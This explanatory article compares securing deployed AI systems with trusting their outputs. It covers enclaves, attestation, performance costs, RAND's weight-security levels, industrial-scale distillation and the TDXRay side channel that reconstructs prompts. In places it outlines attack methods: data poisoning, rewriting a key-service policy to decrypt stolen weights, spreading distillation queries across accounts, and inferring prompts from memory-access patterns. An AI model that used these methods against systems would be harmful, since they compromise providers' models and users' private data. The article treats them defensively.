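# Securing deployed AI systems and trusting their outputs: how the two problems differ and where they overlap

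## What does it mean to secure an AI system, and what does it mean to trust its answers?

Securing an AI system means protecting it from people who would steal it, read the data passing through it, change what it computes or stop it from working. Trusting its answers means having good reason to think they are right. People often confuse the two, partly because engineers use words like "trust" and "integrity" for both, and partly because an attack can make a system give wrong answers. But a thief can copy an excellent model from a poorly guarded server, and a model that nobody can steal, read or alter can still give wrong answers.

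### The parts of the system and the people around it

A deployed AI system can be divided into four parts. The weights are the model's learned numbers, and whoever holds them can run the model. The runtime is the software and hardware that run the model, including serving code, drivers and accelerator chips. The inputs are whatever a user sends, plus any instructions and reference documents the operator adds. The outputs are what the model returns. Engineers call the whole process, from input to output, inference.

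A hospital might send patient notes to a hosted language model and get back a suggested drug dose. If the screen shows 50 mg when the right dose is 5 mg, the doctor can't tell from the number alone what caused the error. An intruder may have swapped the model's weights for a doctored copy, a bug in the runtime may have garbled the arithmetic, or the note may have given the wrong body weight. The system may also have worked as designed, but with a model that never learned how this drug behaves when the kidneys are failing.

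Three parties are usually involved in running the system behind that screen. Irregular, an AI security company formerly called Pattern Labs, describes them in its announcement of a whitepaper written with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The model owner built the model and wants to keep its architecture and weights secret. The data owner, here the hospital, wants to use the model on sensitive records. The service provider, typically a cloud company, supplies the machines. The whitepaper is about meeting both owners' needs on hardware that belongs to someone else, which is a separate problem from whether 50 mg is the right dose.

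### Security, against a stated list of attackers

Security is usually divided into confidentiality, integrity and availability. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines confidentiality as the absence of unauthorised disclosure of information. It defines integrity, for security purposes, as the absence of unauthorised alterations to the system, and availability as readiness to give correct service, for authorised actions only. At the hospital, confidentiality fails if patient notes leak or someone copies the weights, integrity fails if someone without authority changes the weights, the notes or the code, and availability fails if a ward asks for a dose at 3 a.m. and gets no reply.

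Language models add to the list of things to keep secret. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) includes the hidden instructions that an operator gives the model, the logs of users' conversations, and training data, which attackers can sometimes recover word for word by querying the model. The paper notes that the service provider may itself be the adversary when it comes to the logs, since it can read everything on its own servers.

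So a claim that a system is secure is incomplete unless it says against whom. A threat model lists the attackers and means of attack that a protection should withstand, and those it isn't meant to cover. The hospital's system might be secure against a curious technician at the cloud company but not against a visitor who has found a nurse's password.

Vendors of protected hosting now publish such lists. Cohere's *Security Model*, which covers one of that AI company's hosted products, identifies who has no access to prompts and responses, including the operator of the underlying infrastructure, and which threats the design does and does not address. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists what each party is "trusted for" and "not trusted with". In NVIDIA's design, the platform operator supplies the cluster, firmware, network and storage, but the weights become readable only inside a protected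 workload. Designs of this type rely on trusted execution environments, which are areas that hardware isolates from the machine's owner, and on attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about which code is running there. Both documents describe what their vendors intend, so they are evidence of the threat model but not of how well the protection works.

### Reliability, for a stated task

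Reliability is how often a model's outputs are right for a stated task under stated conditions. The conditions matter a lot. A model's success rate on adults is weak evidence of its success rate on newborns, and the same is true when a model tested on tidy typed notes is used on hurried ones full of abbreviations.

"Right" is harder to define. Avižienis and colleagues define reliability as continuity of correct service, and correct service as service that implements the system's function, meaning what people intend the system to do. They distinguish the function from the written specification because a specification can fail to describe it. A service can therefore meet its specification and still fail, and users may recognise the failure only from its consequences. If the hospital's contract asks for "a dose in milligrams for the named drug", an answer of 50 mg meets the contract even if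 the dose is wrong.

This difference largely explains why the two problems need different tools. A computer can check integrity without medical knowledge by comparing the weights it has loaded with a stored fingerprint of the weights it should have loaded. To check the dose, someone has to compare it with a fact about a patient, and the machine has no stored fingerprint of that fact. Security policies are specifications too and can also leave out something that matters. But an organisation can usually write down who may change the weights, whereas it wouldn't need the model if it could write down the right dose for every patient.

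Wrong answers are also hard to notice. Avižienis and colleagues classify failures by whether the content or the timing is wrong, and by whether the system signals the problem to its users. In their terms, the 50 mg answer is an unsignalled content failure. Everyone on the ward would notice a crashed server, but this answer arrives on time, in the correct format and with no warning.

### "Trusted" and "trustworthy"

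Security engineers call a component *trusted* if its failure can hurt you, and *trustworthy* if it deserves to be relied on. They don't mean "trusted" as praise, the way people ordinarily do. The hospital trusts the chips in the cloud company's data centre in this sense even if nobody at the hospital has ever thought about them. Much of security engineering consists of reducing the number of trusted components, so that fewer failures can do damage.

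Avižienis and colleagues, who study faults, reach nearly the same view. They define trust as accepted dependence. That acceptance may be written into a contract, unthinking, or even unwilling if there is no alternative. The less one system does to tolerate another's failures, the more it trusts that other system. A hospital that sends a model's suggested doses straight to an infusion pump trusts the model with patients' lives, while a hospital where a pharmacist checks every dose trusts it only a little, even though the model is equally good in both. They treat the justification for that dependence separately, defining dependability as the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted.

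The word "trustworthy" is also ambiguous unless the writer specifies what the thing is trusted to do. Anthropic, introducing its work with Pattern Labs, describes encrypted data that only "servers that can prove themselves trustworthy" are able to read. That proof covers which code the server runs, and therefore who can see the data. A server could pass that test and still return the wrong dose, 50 mg. The claim is reasonable as a statement about confidentiality, but a hospital manager could easily take it as a claim about medicine.

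### Where the two problems share a vocabulary

The 2004 taxonomy grew out of an effort that began in 1980, when a joint committee of fault-tolerance researchers set out to agree on terms. By then, the dependability and security research communities had diverged. Dependability researchers studied breakdowns and mistakes, but came to see that non-malicious faults were only part of their problem. Security researchers had concentrated on secrecy and realized that integrity and availability needed more attention. The taxonomy covers the concerns of both communities, including some attributes that belong to both dependability and security.

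| Attribute | What it means | Dependability | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Continuity of correct service | Yes | |
| Safety | No catastrophic consequences for users or the environment | Yes | |
| Maintainability | Ability to undergo modification and repair | Yes | |
| Availability | Readiness for correct service | Yes | Yes, for authorised actions only |
| Integrity | No improper alterations to the system | Yes | Yes, where "improper" means "unauthorised" |
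| Confidentiality | No unauthorised disclosure of information | | Yes |

The integrity row covers two meanings of the word. For dependability, integrity means the absence of *improper* alterations of any origin, including damage from a failing memory chip or a botched update by an authorised administrator. Security uses a narrower sense that rules out only *unauthorised* alterations. Someone who says that a system "has integrity" may mean either.

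Safety and reliability are also separate properties. A model that declined every dosing question would never recommend a poisonous dose, but it would be unreliable because it would never give a correct answer.

The taxonomy also describes failures as a chain of fault, error and failure. A fault is the cause, such as a flaw in the serving code, and it can lie dormant for years until some input activates it. It then produces an error, which is an incorrect part of the system's internal state, such as a number in memory that is ten times too large. If the error spreads until it reaches the user, the service fails. Many errors never reach the user, because something overwrites the bad number first or a safeguard catches it.

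Attacks fit into the same chain. An attack is a malicious external fault, and to succeed it usually needs a vulnerability, which is an internal fault that lets the external one do harm. Avižienis and colleagues observe that the vulnerability is typically an ordinary software flaw that a developer introduced without malicious intent.

### Sorting by intent

More recent writing on AI tends to use the terms "safety" and "security", and several authors have tried to distinguish them. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) does so by intent. It defines AI safety as avoiding *unintended* harmful outcomes despite uncertainty about inputs, goals, training data or the conditions of use. It defines AI security as staying resilient against *intentional* attacks and preserving confidentiality, integrity and availability when adversaries are present. Misreading an X-ray because of an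 artefact in the image is a safety problem, while poisoning the training data to skew diagnoses, or stealing patient records, is a security problem.

They illustrate the boundary with an example in which Alice sends Bob a message $m$ over a noisy line, along with a checksum $S = \text{CRC}(m)$, a short number computed from the message. Bob receives some message $m'$, computes $\text{CRC}(m')$ and compares it with $S$. If noise has flipped a few bits, the two will almost certainly differ. But the checksum is useless against Eve, who can alter the message and compute a new checksum to match. Against Eve, Alice needs a message authentication code, $S = \text{MAC}(m, k)$, which depends on a key $k$ that only she and Bob know. The main practical argument for keeping the two fields distinct is that accidents and adversaries require different tools.

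Qi and colleagues had earlier drawn a slightly different line. For them safety is about harm that a system might do to the world outside it, and security is about protecting the system itself from malicious outsiders. They were less interested in policing the boundary than in making sure that nobody forgets either side of it, and their best argument concerns probability. Safety work can usually treat failures as random and try to make them rare on average:

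$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(f_\theta(x),\, y)\big]$$

Here $x$ is an input such as a patient note, $y$ is the right answer, $f_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, and $L$ measures how bad the mistake is. Security work has to assume that someone is looking for the worst case. In the same notation, one standard way to write the goal is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\max_{a \in A} L(f_\theta(a(x)),\, y)\big]$$

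where $A$ is the set of changes that the threat model allows an attacker to make to the input. The gap between the two can be enormous. Say that some odd phrasing in a note triggers a tenfold overdose, and that it turns up by chance once in a million notes. A hospital group that sends 10,000 notes a day would meet it about once every hundred days. An attacker who knows the phrasing, and can write into the notes, can trigger it whenever they like.

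A good average is therefore weak evidence about attacks. It also follows, as Qi and colleagues also stress, that a safeguard may be well worth having even if a determined attacker can defeat it, because it may prevent many accidents.

Organisations sometimes attend to safety and forget security. Medical-device makers in the United States already followed risk-management rules for safety, but the Food and Drug Administration had to issue guidance in 2014 to make sure that they considered cybersecurity, and legislation followed in 2022. Qi and colleagues searched a 2023 technical report on one of Meta's Llama language models and found "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, with none of the five referring to attacks on the model. Translation makes the problem worse because Chinese (*anquan*) and Russian (*bezopasnost*) each use a single word for both safety and security.

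### Why intent does not settle the matter

Someone deciding whether to rely on an answer needs to consider more than intent, although intent is a reasonable way to divide research fields and may matter a good deal in court. Qi and colleagues suggest that in the United States, a company whose unguarded model causes harm could be liable, while deliberate circumvention of reasonable safeguards might break the causal link between the company and the harm.

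Suppose a compiler, the program that translates a model's code into instructions for a particular chip, has a bug that drops a step of the arithmetic for certain inputs. The weights are intact and nobody has attacked the system, but the chip has not performed the computation that the model owner specified, and the hospital gets 50 mg. Under the intent-based definitions, this cannot be a security failure because there is no adversary. It is a familiar kind of fault in the 2004 taxonomy, in which Avižienis and colleagues note that some development faults come from faulty tools. The bug also breaks computational integrity, the property that the stated model processed the stated input and produced the stated output without alteration. An engineer could find the bug by running the same note on a machine known to be sound and comparing the results, and the same test would reveal sabotage.

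Intent is also often unknown when somebody has to act. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that some cases are ambiguous even in hindsight. Some people feed a chatbot hostile inputs out of curiosity or for fun, as happened with Microsoft's Tay, and it's hard to say whether they count as adversaries. A pharmacist looking at 50 mg has much less information to judge by.

In the message example, the authentication code is meant to detect tampering by Eve, but it also detects line noise. If Alice means to write "5 mg" and writes "50 mg", however, the checksum and the authentication code both match, and Bob receives the mistake unaltered. Sorting by intent puts both Alice's slip and the line noise under safety, even though they need completely different remedies. It therefore helps to also sort failures by whether the computation itself went wrong.

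| | Nobody meant harm | Somebody meant harm |
|---|---|---|
| **The computation differs from the one specified** | A compiler bug drops a step of the arithmetic | An intruder swaps the weights |
| **The computation is exactly as specified, and the dose is wrong** | The model never learned how kidney failure changes the dose | Someone planted false dosing tables in the training data, and the model learned them |

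For the hospital, the rows matter at least as much as the columns. Anyone with a trustworthy reference copy can in principle detect a problem in the top row without knowing any medicine, but detecting one in the bottom row requires some independent way of knowing the right dose. The two problems are hardest to separate in the bottom-right cell. Planting false data (data poisoning) is plainly an attack, but it is over by the time the hospital sends its note, and every later check on the weights and the code will pass.

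### How the rules name the two

Regulators and standards bodies have mostly put both problems on one list. The best-known American list is in the *AI Risk Management Framework*, a voluntary guide that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, released on 26 January 2023. It describes trustworthy AI systems as valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; and fair, with harmful bias managed. "Trustworthy" covers much more here than it does in a claim about servers. Security and reliability are separate entries, so meeting one does not count towards meeting the other.

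NIST is revising version 1.0, which remains the published text. In February, ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department, NIST's parent, was preparing targeted changes to fit the administration's AI agenda, and that nine trade associations had asked the department to keep the framework's core structure. A NIST concept note for a critical infrastructure version still builds on the same trustworthiness characteristics.

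NIST may separate the two further in its guidance on handling incidents. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, from November 2026, the agency is considering a Part A for cybersecurity incidents that involve AI, and a possible Part B for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. The reason MeriTalk gives, which fits the hospital well, is that a technically secure system can still do harm through incorrect outputs.

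In the European Union, Article 15 of the AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. Providers must declare accuracy levels, and the metrics behind them, in the instructions for use. Robustness means resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies inside the system or around it, while cybersecurity means resilience against unauthorised third parties who try to alter the system's use, outputs or performance.

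The four examples in the table above fit these categories fairly easily. The gap in the model's knowledge of kidney failure is a matter of accuracy, and the compiler bug is a matter of robustness. The swapped weights and the planted dosing tables fall under cybersecurity, where the article names data poisoning. The boundaries are still unclear, because the cybersecurity paragraph ends its list of attacks with "model flaws", which need no attacker. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions and in the parallel ones for general-purpose models. The article also requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without specifying what that is, and leaves the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods of measurement.

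Article 15 does not bind anyone yet. The Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted that July, postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the laws listed in Annex I. Annex I includes medical-device law, so a dosing tool like the hospital's would most likely have until August 2028.

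## How are a deployed model's weights, inputs and running code protected?

Laws like the AI Act require cybersecurity but mostly let engineers choose the tools. Engineers start with encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read them. Data can be *at rest* (on a disk), *in transit* (crossing a network) or *in use* (in the memory of a machine that is computing with them). Standard products protect data well at rest and in transit. Data in use are much harder to protect, because a chip can't normally compute with encrypted data.

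### Why ordinary inference needs everything decrypted

A language model turns text into numbers and multiplies them by its weights, layer after layer. Much simplified, one layer computes

$$h = \sigma(Wx)$$

where $x$ is the list of numbers that stands for the input, $W$ is a table of weights and $\sigma$ is a simple fixed function. Ordinary encryption deliberately destroys the arithmetic relations between numbers, so multiplying an encrypted $W$ by an encrypted $x$ gives noise and not an encrypted $h$. The chip needs the real values. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, list what this leaves readable on a normal server: the prompt, the generated text, the model's working record of the conversation, and the weights. The host's operating system can read all of it. So can the hypervisor, which is the software that divides one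 machine among several customers, and so can someone with physical access.

Homomorphic encryption would avoid the problem. It is a family of schemes in which computing on encrypted data gives an encrypted version of the right result:

$$\text{Dec}\big(\text{Eval}(f, \text{Enc}(x))\big) = f(x)$$

A hospital could send an encrypted patient note to a cloud company, which could run the model on the note without being able to read it. Only the hospital could decrypt the suggested dose.

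Homomorphic encryption is very slow. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) puts the overhead at up to 10,000 times, with some schemes taking minutes to run small image-recognition networks. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) gives a range of 100 to 10,000 times, both for homomorphic encryption and for multi-party computation, in which several parties compute a result jointly without showing each other their data. An answer that normally takes two seconds would then take between about three minutes and five and a half hours. *Confidential LLM Inference* also points out that homomorphic encryption doesn't protect integrity. The cloud company could run a different function on the encrypted note, and the hospital would decrypt the result without noticing. Intel, which sells competing hardware, partly funded that paper, but *Confidential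 Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025) also judged homomorphic encryption too immature for inference at this scale.

The practical approach is to decrypt the data only inside a trusted execution environment, or enclave, where even the machine's own operating system can't read the memory. Debugging tools don't work there either, so an operator can't use them to watch or alter the computation.

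### Confidential inference, step by step

Pattern Labs and Anthropic set out a reference design, which goes roughly as follows when it protects both the weights and the user's data.

1. The model owner encrypts the weights with a data key and puts them in ordinary cloud storage. A key management service holds the data key or, more commonly, a second key that unlocks it.
2. The cloud company's machine starts an enclave. The hardware computes hashes of the enclave's program, its operating system and the boot process. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the original, and engineers call this step measurement.
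3. The enclave generates a fresh pair of keys and keeps the private one to itself. The hardware signs a document containing the measurements and the public key. This document is the attestation.
4. The key service checks the signature and compares the measurements with a list that the model owner has approved. If both checks pass, it encrypts the data key with the enclave's public key and sends it back.
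5. The enclave recovers the data key, decrypts the weights and loads the model.
6. The hospital's software obtains an attestation too, checks it in the same way, and encrypts the patient note with the enclave's public key.
7. The enclave decrypts the note, runs the model and returns an encrypted reply that only the hospital can open.

The enclave has no network connection of its own. Programs on the host carry its messages back and forth, but they handle only encrypted data.

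The check in step 4 can be written compactly. Let $m$ be the measurements, $p$ the enclave's public key, $s$ the hardware's signature and $A$ the approved list. Then

$$\text{release the key} \iff \text{Verify}\big((m, p), s\big) = 1 \;\text{ and }\; m \in A$$

The signature has to cover the public key $p$ as well as the measurement $m$. Otherwise the cloud company could attach its own public key to a genuine measurement and receive a data key that it could decrypt.

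A thief who copies the encrypted files can't read them immediately, but might keep them in the hope that someone later breaks the encryption. Reading the weights requires satisfying the key service's policy, which makes the policy itself a target. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an attacker who takes over the model owner's administrator account at Amazon's cloud. Without attacking the enclave, the attacker finds the encrypted weights in storage, edits the policy to approve their own request and decrypts the weights.

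The model owner can avoid that by running the key service on its own machine, but then it has to make the service secure and connect it over an outside network. Putting the key service inside the enclave is safer still, because the key stays there permanently, but this is awkward to engineer because some enclaves have no permanent storage. Whichever option it chooses, the owner has to keep the approved list up to date. If an old enclave program has a known flaw and its hash is still on the list, an attacker can start that program, receive the key through the normal procedure and exploit the flaw.

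Not every service includes steps 6 and 7. In a simpler design, the hospital's software encrypts the note only as far as the cloud company's front-end server, which decrypts it and passes it to the enclave. The cloud company can then read the patient notes, although the weights are still hidden from it. A provider could truthfully say it uses confidential computing and still be able to read every note, so a customer needs to ask whose data the enclave protects.

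### Why a hash needs an audit behind it

An attestation identifies the code in the enclave but doesn't show what that code does. The hardware would sign the hash of a program that copied every patient note to a stranger's server, so someone has to read the source code before its hash goes on an approved list.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic want every party to be able to check that the enclave program doesn't leak secrets. If only the model owner and the cloud company share the source, each can check that the program protects its own secrets and its clients', but the hospital has to trust them. Publishing the source lets the hospital check too. This does the model owner little harm, because the enclave program is a generic loader that contains no secrets, and the weights and architecture arrive later, encrypted.

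The hardware measures the finished program, not its source code, so reading the source won't reveal code that the builder or an intruder on the build machine could have added during the build. The cleanest remedy is a reproducible build, which produces exactly the same bytes every time. The model owner publishes the finished program, and the cloud company and the hospital each build it from the audited source and compare hashes. If all the hashes match, the hash in the attestation corresponds to code that people have read. Every stage has to be reproducible, including the compiler, the tool that packages the program with its libraries, and the tool that turns the package into an enclave image. Where that isn't feasible, specialists can use analysis tools to compare the finished program with the source, or the parties can rely on a third party that has already done so.

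The tools used to build an enclave also need scrutiny. Two researchers showed in a 2016 conference talk that the build utilities for one kind of enclave came from the vendor's website over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have replaced them with malicious versions. The Pattern Labs and Anthropic whitepaper, which cites the talk, recommends starting from an empty image and adding only the libraries that the loader needs.

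NVIDIA's published threat model for protected hosting is less strict. It says that in practice the parties don't need unrestricted access to each other's source code. They can agree on signed files, measured builds, permitted network paths and logging rules, with source review or reproducible builds for high-assurance deployments. This may be commercially realistic, but the hospital learns less from the attestation. If it has only the model owner's signature, it must trust that the owner built the program honestly. NVIDIA lists a malicious image from the model provider and an application that logs what users send among the threats its design doesn't protect against.

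### Extending the enclave to the GPU

Enclaves began on ordinary processors (CPUs), but large models run on accelerators, usually graphics processors (GPUs), which are separate devices with their own memory. If a CPU enclave decrypts the weights and sends them to an unprotected GPU, anyone who can read the GPU's memory or listen to the connection between the two can steal the weights.

Some designs attach an ordinary GPU to the CPU enclave and use hardware rules to stop other programs on the machine from reaching it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say this is not fully secure, because the data cross from CPU to GPU unencrypted. A stronger option is a GPU with built-in confidential computing, which disables its own debugging and measuring features during the computation and supplies its own attestation. In principle, such a GPU could hold the decryption key itself, and the CPU would only forward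 encrypted data that it couldn't read. In NVIDIA's current products, however, the CPU also needs an enclave, which decrypts the data, re-encrypts them for the GPU and sends them across.

GPU encryption has expanded with each generation. NVIDIA's H100 encrypts traffic between the CPU and GPU, but Chrapek and colleagues note that it doesn't encrypt the GPU's own memory or protect NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs. The lack of NVLink protection is a serious limitation for models too large for one GPU. Chrapek and colleagues report that the next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both GPU memory and NVLink traffic. According to NVIDIA, Blackwell servers support confidential computing across up to eight GPUs.

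NVIDIA fuses a private signing key into each GPU at manufacture. Its attestation service checks the GPU's signed report and the CPU's measurements against known-good values. No one should release the decryption key for the weights until this check passes. The check typically happens once, at start-up, so it doesn't slow down individual requests.

### What the protection costs

Recent measurements mostly show that enclaves are fast enough for serious AI if someone has tuned the software. Earlier researchers often assumed they were too slow.

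| Measurement | Set-up | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | Llama 2 7B on one H100 rented from Microsoft's cloud | 4–8% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | Llama 2 on a single Intel server processor, no GPU | Under 10% |
| Asad and Grunseid | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion weights) on four B200s, tuned | About 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | The same model on eight B200s, tuned | About 3% |
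| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 with a standard serving program, untuned | 35–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Training on eight B200s | 10–13% |
| NVIDIA | Qwen3.5-397B on a B300 server | 1.0–7.5% |

Asad and Grunseid ran each workload on the same physical machine with protection on and then off, changing nothing else, and traced where the time went. Protection hardly affected the GPU's arithmetic, and most of the slowdown came from communication. Because the command channel is encrypted, each command from the CPU to the GPU took about 15.7 microseconds with protection on, compared with 3.5 with it off. They then simulated one step of text generation, which involves about 181 such commands. Sending the commands one at a time made the protected run take 2.41 times as long as the unprotected one. Recording the whole sequence in advance and submitting it as a single unit reduced that to 1.04 times.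 This explains how protection can reduce performance by 1% or by nearly 40% on similar hardware.

The other main source of overhead is encrypted traffic between GPUs, which tuning can't remove. This overhead rises when a model is spread over more GPUs that must constantly exchange results, and it accounts for all of the overhead in training. Chrapek and colleagues found a similar effect on CPUs. Spreading the work over two processors raised the overhead to 12–24% with one of Intel's two enclave technologies and up to 230% with the other.

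NVIDIA says protected inference reaches "up to 98%" of normal speed, but its own table shows that the slowdown depends on the load. Throughput fell by 7.5% with short prompts and 128 simultaneous requests, but never by more than 3.6% with long prompts.

Everyone who took these measurements had some commercial connection to the technology. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, NVIDIA sells the chips, and Intel gave Chrapek's group money and hardware. But the figures for tuned inference agree fairly closely across different chips and models, and a reader with the same hardware could repeat most of the tests. The hospital could probably accept a performance loss of a few per cent. None of these studies tested whether the protection withstands an attack, and the answer to that question is less reassuring.

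### How much protection do the weights need?

The best-known attempt to answer this question is *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024). RAND, an American research organisation, interviewed about thirty experts from AI companies, government and the security industry, and defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers each should stop.

| Level | Attacks it should stop | Independent layers of defence | Confidential computing |
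|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Not specified | Not required |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attempts by professionals | Not specified | Not required |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Two | Not required |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Four | Required when available |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Eight | Required when available |

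RAND sets three conditions for confidential computing at SL4 and above. The enclave must resist physical attack, which GPU enclaves did not do at the time. The key that encrypts the weights must be generated in the enclave and stay there, so it cannot be left with the cloud company's key service. The enclave may run only signed code that was specified and audited in advance, and that code may output only the model's response.

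Besides encryption, RAND's SL4 list includes hardware that limits how much data can leave the protected machines, for example to 5% of the size of the weights per year. For a one-terabyte model that is 50 gigabytes a year, so a thief who used the whole allowance would need twenty years to take a full copy. The limit works because text is tiny compared with weights, and it doesn't depend on any key staying secret. The experts nearly all agreed on the value of confidential computing but disagreed sharply about this limit. Some thought it was incredibly useful and had little effect on legitimate work, while others thought it was ineffective and very disruptive.

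RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. A non-profit task force has since begun writing a standard for it, aimed at 2028 or 2029. The first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assumes attacks comparable to a thousand experts working for years with up to $1 billion, and finds current chips inadequate against them. On NVIDIA's Blackwell, memory isolation and code verification depend on the CPU's enclave, whereas the draft calls for the accelerator to control them itself. Commercial threat models also leave out physical attacks, and current chips can't stop an attacker from combining individually authorised operations to leak data. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, proposes instead a tamper-resistant module that would store the weights, do all the computation inside and expose only a minimal interface.

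These levels are about keeping weights secret. RAND says explicitly that protecting a model's integrity is outside its scope.

### Who is harmed when weights are stolen

Theft of a model's weights mainly hurts the owner and the public. The owner loses exclusive control of something expensive to build. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief can then run the model for a fraction of a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one), with no monitoring and none of the owner's restrictions. If the model can help someone plan a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, the theft can also endanger the public. The loss is permanent. RAND counts at least one and arguably two irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time, based on news reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral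 model in 2024.

If someone stole a copy of the weights of a model used by a hospital, the hospital would notice nothing, because copying a file doesn't change it. The model would give the same answers as before, including the wrong ones. The thief might study the copy to find inputs that mislead the original, but that would be a further attack. To change the hospital's answers directly, the thief would need to be able to write to the weights as well as read them.

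### Copying a model without touching the weights

Someone who wants a model's abilities doesn't necessarily need its weights. In distillation, a "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher" by training on the teacher's outputs. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief, describes it as a cheap and widely used way of transferring abilities from a large model to a small one. A developer might do it to its own model to get a faster version. Using the notation of the earlier formulas, with $g_\phi$ as the student, the training goal is roughly

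$$\min_\phi \sum_i L\big(g_\phi(x_i),\, f_\theta(x_i)\big)$$

The student's developer needs the teacher's answers $f_\theta(x_i)$ to many questions, but not the weights $\theta$. The student also learns to match the teacher's answer instead of the right answer $y$, so a perfect student of the hospital's model would also suggest 50 mg.

On 8 September 2026, three US agencies (the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) accused six Chinese companies of distilling American AI models on an industrial scale. According to MeriTalk, the advisory names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and alleges they have extracted billions of tokens over millions of interactions since at least late 2024. The targets were versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique. They object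 to coordinated extraction that evades the providers' controls by spreading requests over many accounts, cloud platforms, resellers and grey-market proxies known as "transfer stations", according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. The advisory, as quoted by Defense One (2026), says these routes violate the American companies' terms of use.

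The confidential inference procedure doesn't prevent distillation, because the enclave has to send readable answers to paying customers, including the distiller. Monitoring how people use the service can help. From SL3 upwards, RAND recommends looking for queries that resemble distillation, including unusual volumes, and pooling the evidence across accounts to catch an attacker with many fake identities. End-to-end encryption makes suspicious prompts harder to detect, because the provider can't read them. The provider could run the detector inside the enclave, but then that code would need auditing too, and anything it reported outside the enclave could leak information.

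Copying by distillation may also be less complete than theft. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, a White House official, argues that distilled models' abilities may not hold up as detection improves. A company with stolen weights would have the model itself and would keep it even if detection improved.

### Who offers this protection today

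The building blocks for this protection are commercially available. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, Google Cloud's Confidential Space and Microsoft Azure's confidential virtual machines. Amazon promises in its service terms that its operators have no access to data on its Nitro machines, and NCC Group, an outside security firm, reviewed that claim in 2023. In 2025, Chrapek and colleagues found that Microsoft and Google offered protected H100s. Some model developers, including Cohere, sell hosting with similar protection.

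Apple announced a version for consumers, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024. In 2025, Meta announced its own, Private Processing for WhatsApp, and Google announced Private AI Compute. The companies say that the user's device verifies the server before sending it a request.

Adoption of confidential computing is still at an early stage. Forough and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by the market researcher IDC, in which 18% of more than 600 IT leaders said their organisation used it in production and 57% said they were piloting or testing it. The survey covered every kind of confidential computing, so the share running language models this way is presumably lower.

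Customers of an ordinary model interface can't assume that they have this protection. Anthropic's name is on the whitepaper, but it describes a reference design, not how Anthropic serves Claude. Customers can check whether the provider supplies an attestation that their own software can verify before it sends anything. Without one, the hospital's encryption ends at the provider's servers, and the privacy of its patient notes depends on a contract.

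## How well do the hardware protections hold?

The speed tests did not check whether anyone can break into an enclave. Since October 2025, other researchers have published several breaks of Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, the processor technologies behind much of today's protected AI hosting. Both protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that one customer rents on a shared server. Some of the breaks expose secrets, and others produce false attestations. Some require physical access to the server, but others only require the cloud company's own software to be hostile, which these products are meant to withstand.

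### Reading prompts while memory stays encrypted

Before a language model can process a prompt, a program called a tokenizer looks up each piece of text in a table and replaces it with a number. On Intel TDX, the host can't read the prompt or the table, but it can detect which small blocks of memory the tokenizer accesses and in what order. In *TDXRay* (2026), Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues used this information to reconstruct users' prompts without decrypting anything. On average, the reconstructions were 91.5% similar to the originals for Llama 3.2 and 94.2% for Gemma 3. Engineers call this type of leak, through timing or memory use, a side channel.

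The attacker in this case controls the host's software but has no physical access to the machine. Hornetz and colleagues tested three generations of Intel server chips and found all of them vulnerable. A protected GPU doesn't help, because the tokenizer runs on the CPU. The researchers notified Intel in November 2025, along with the companies that publicly rely on confidential computing for private AI, including Apple, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

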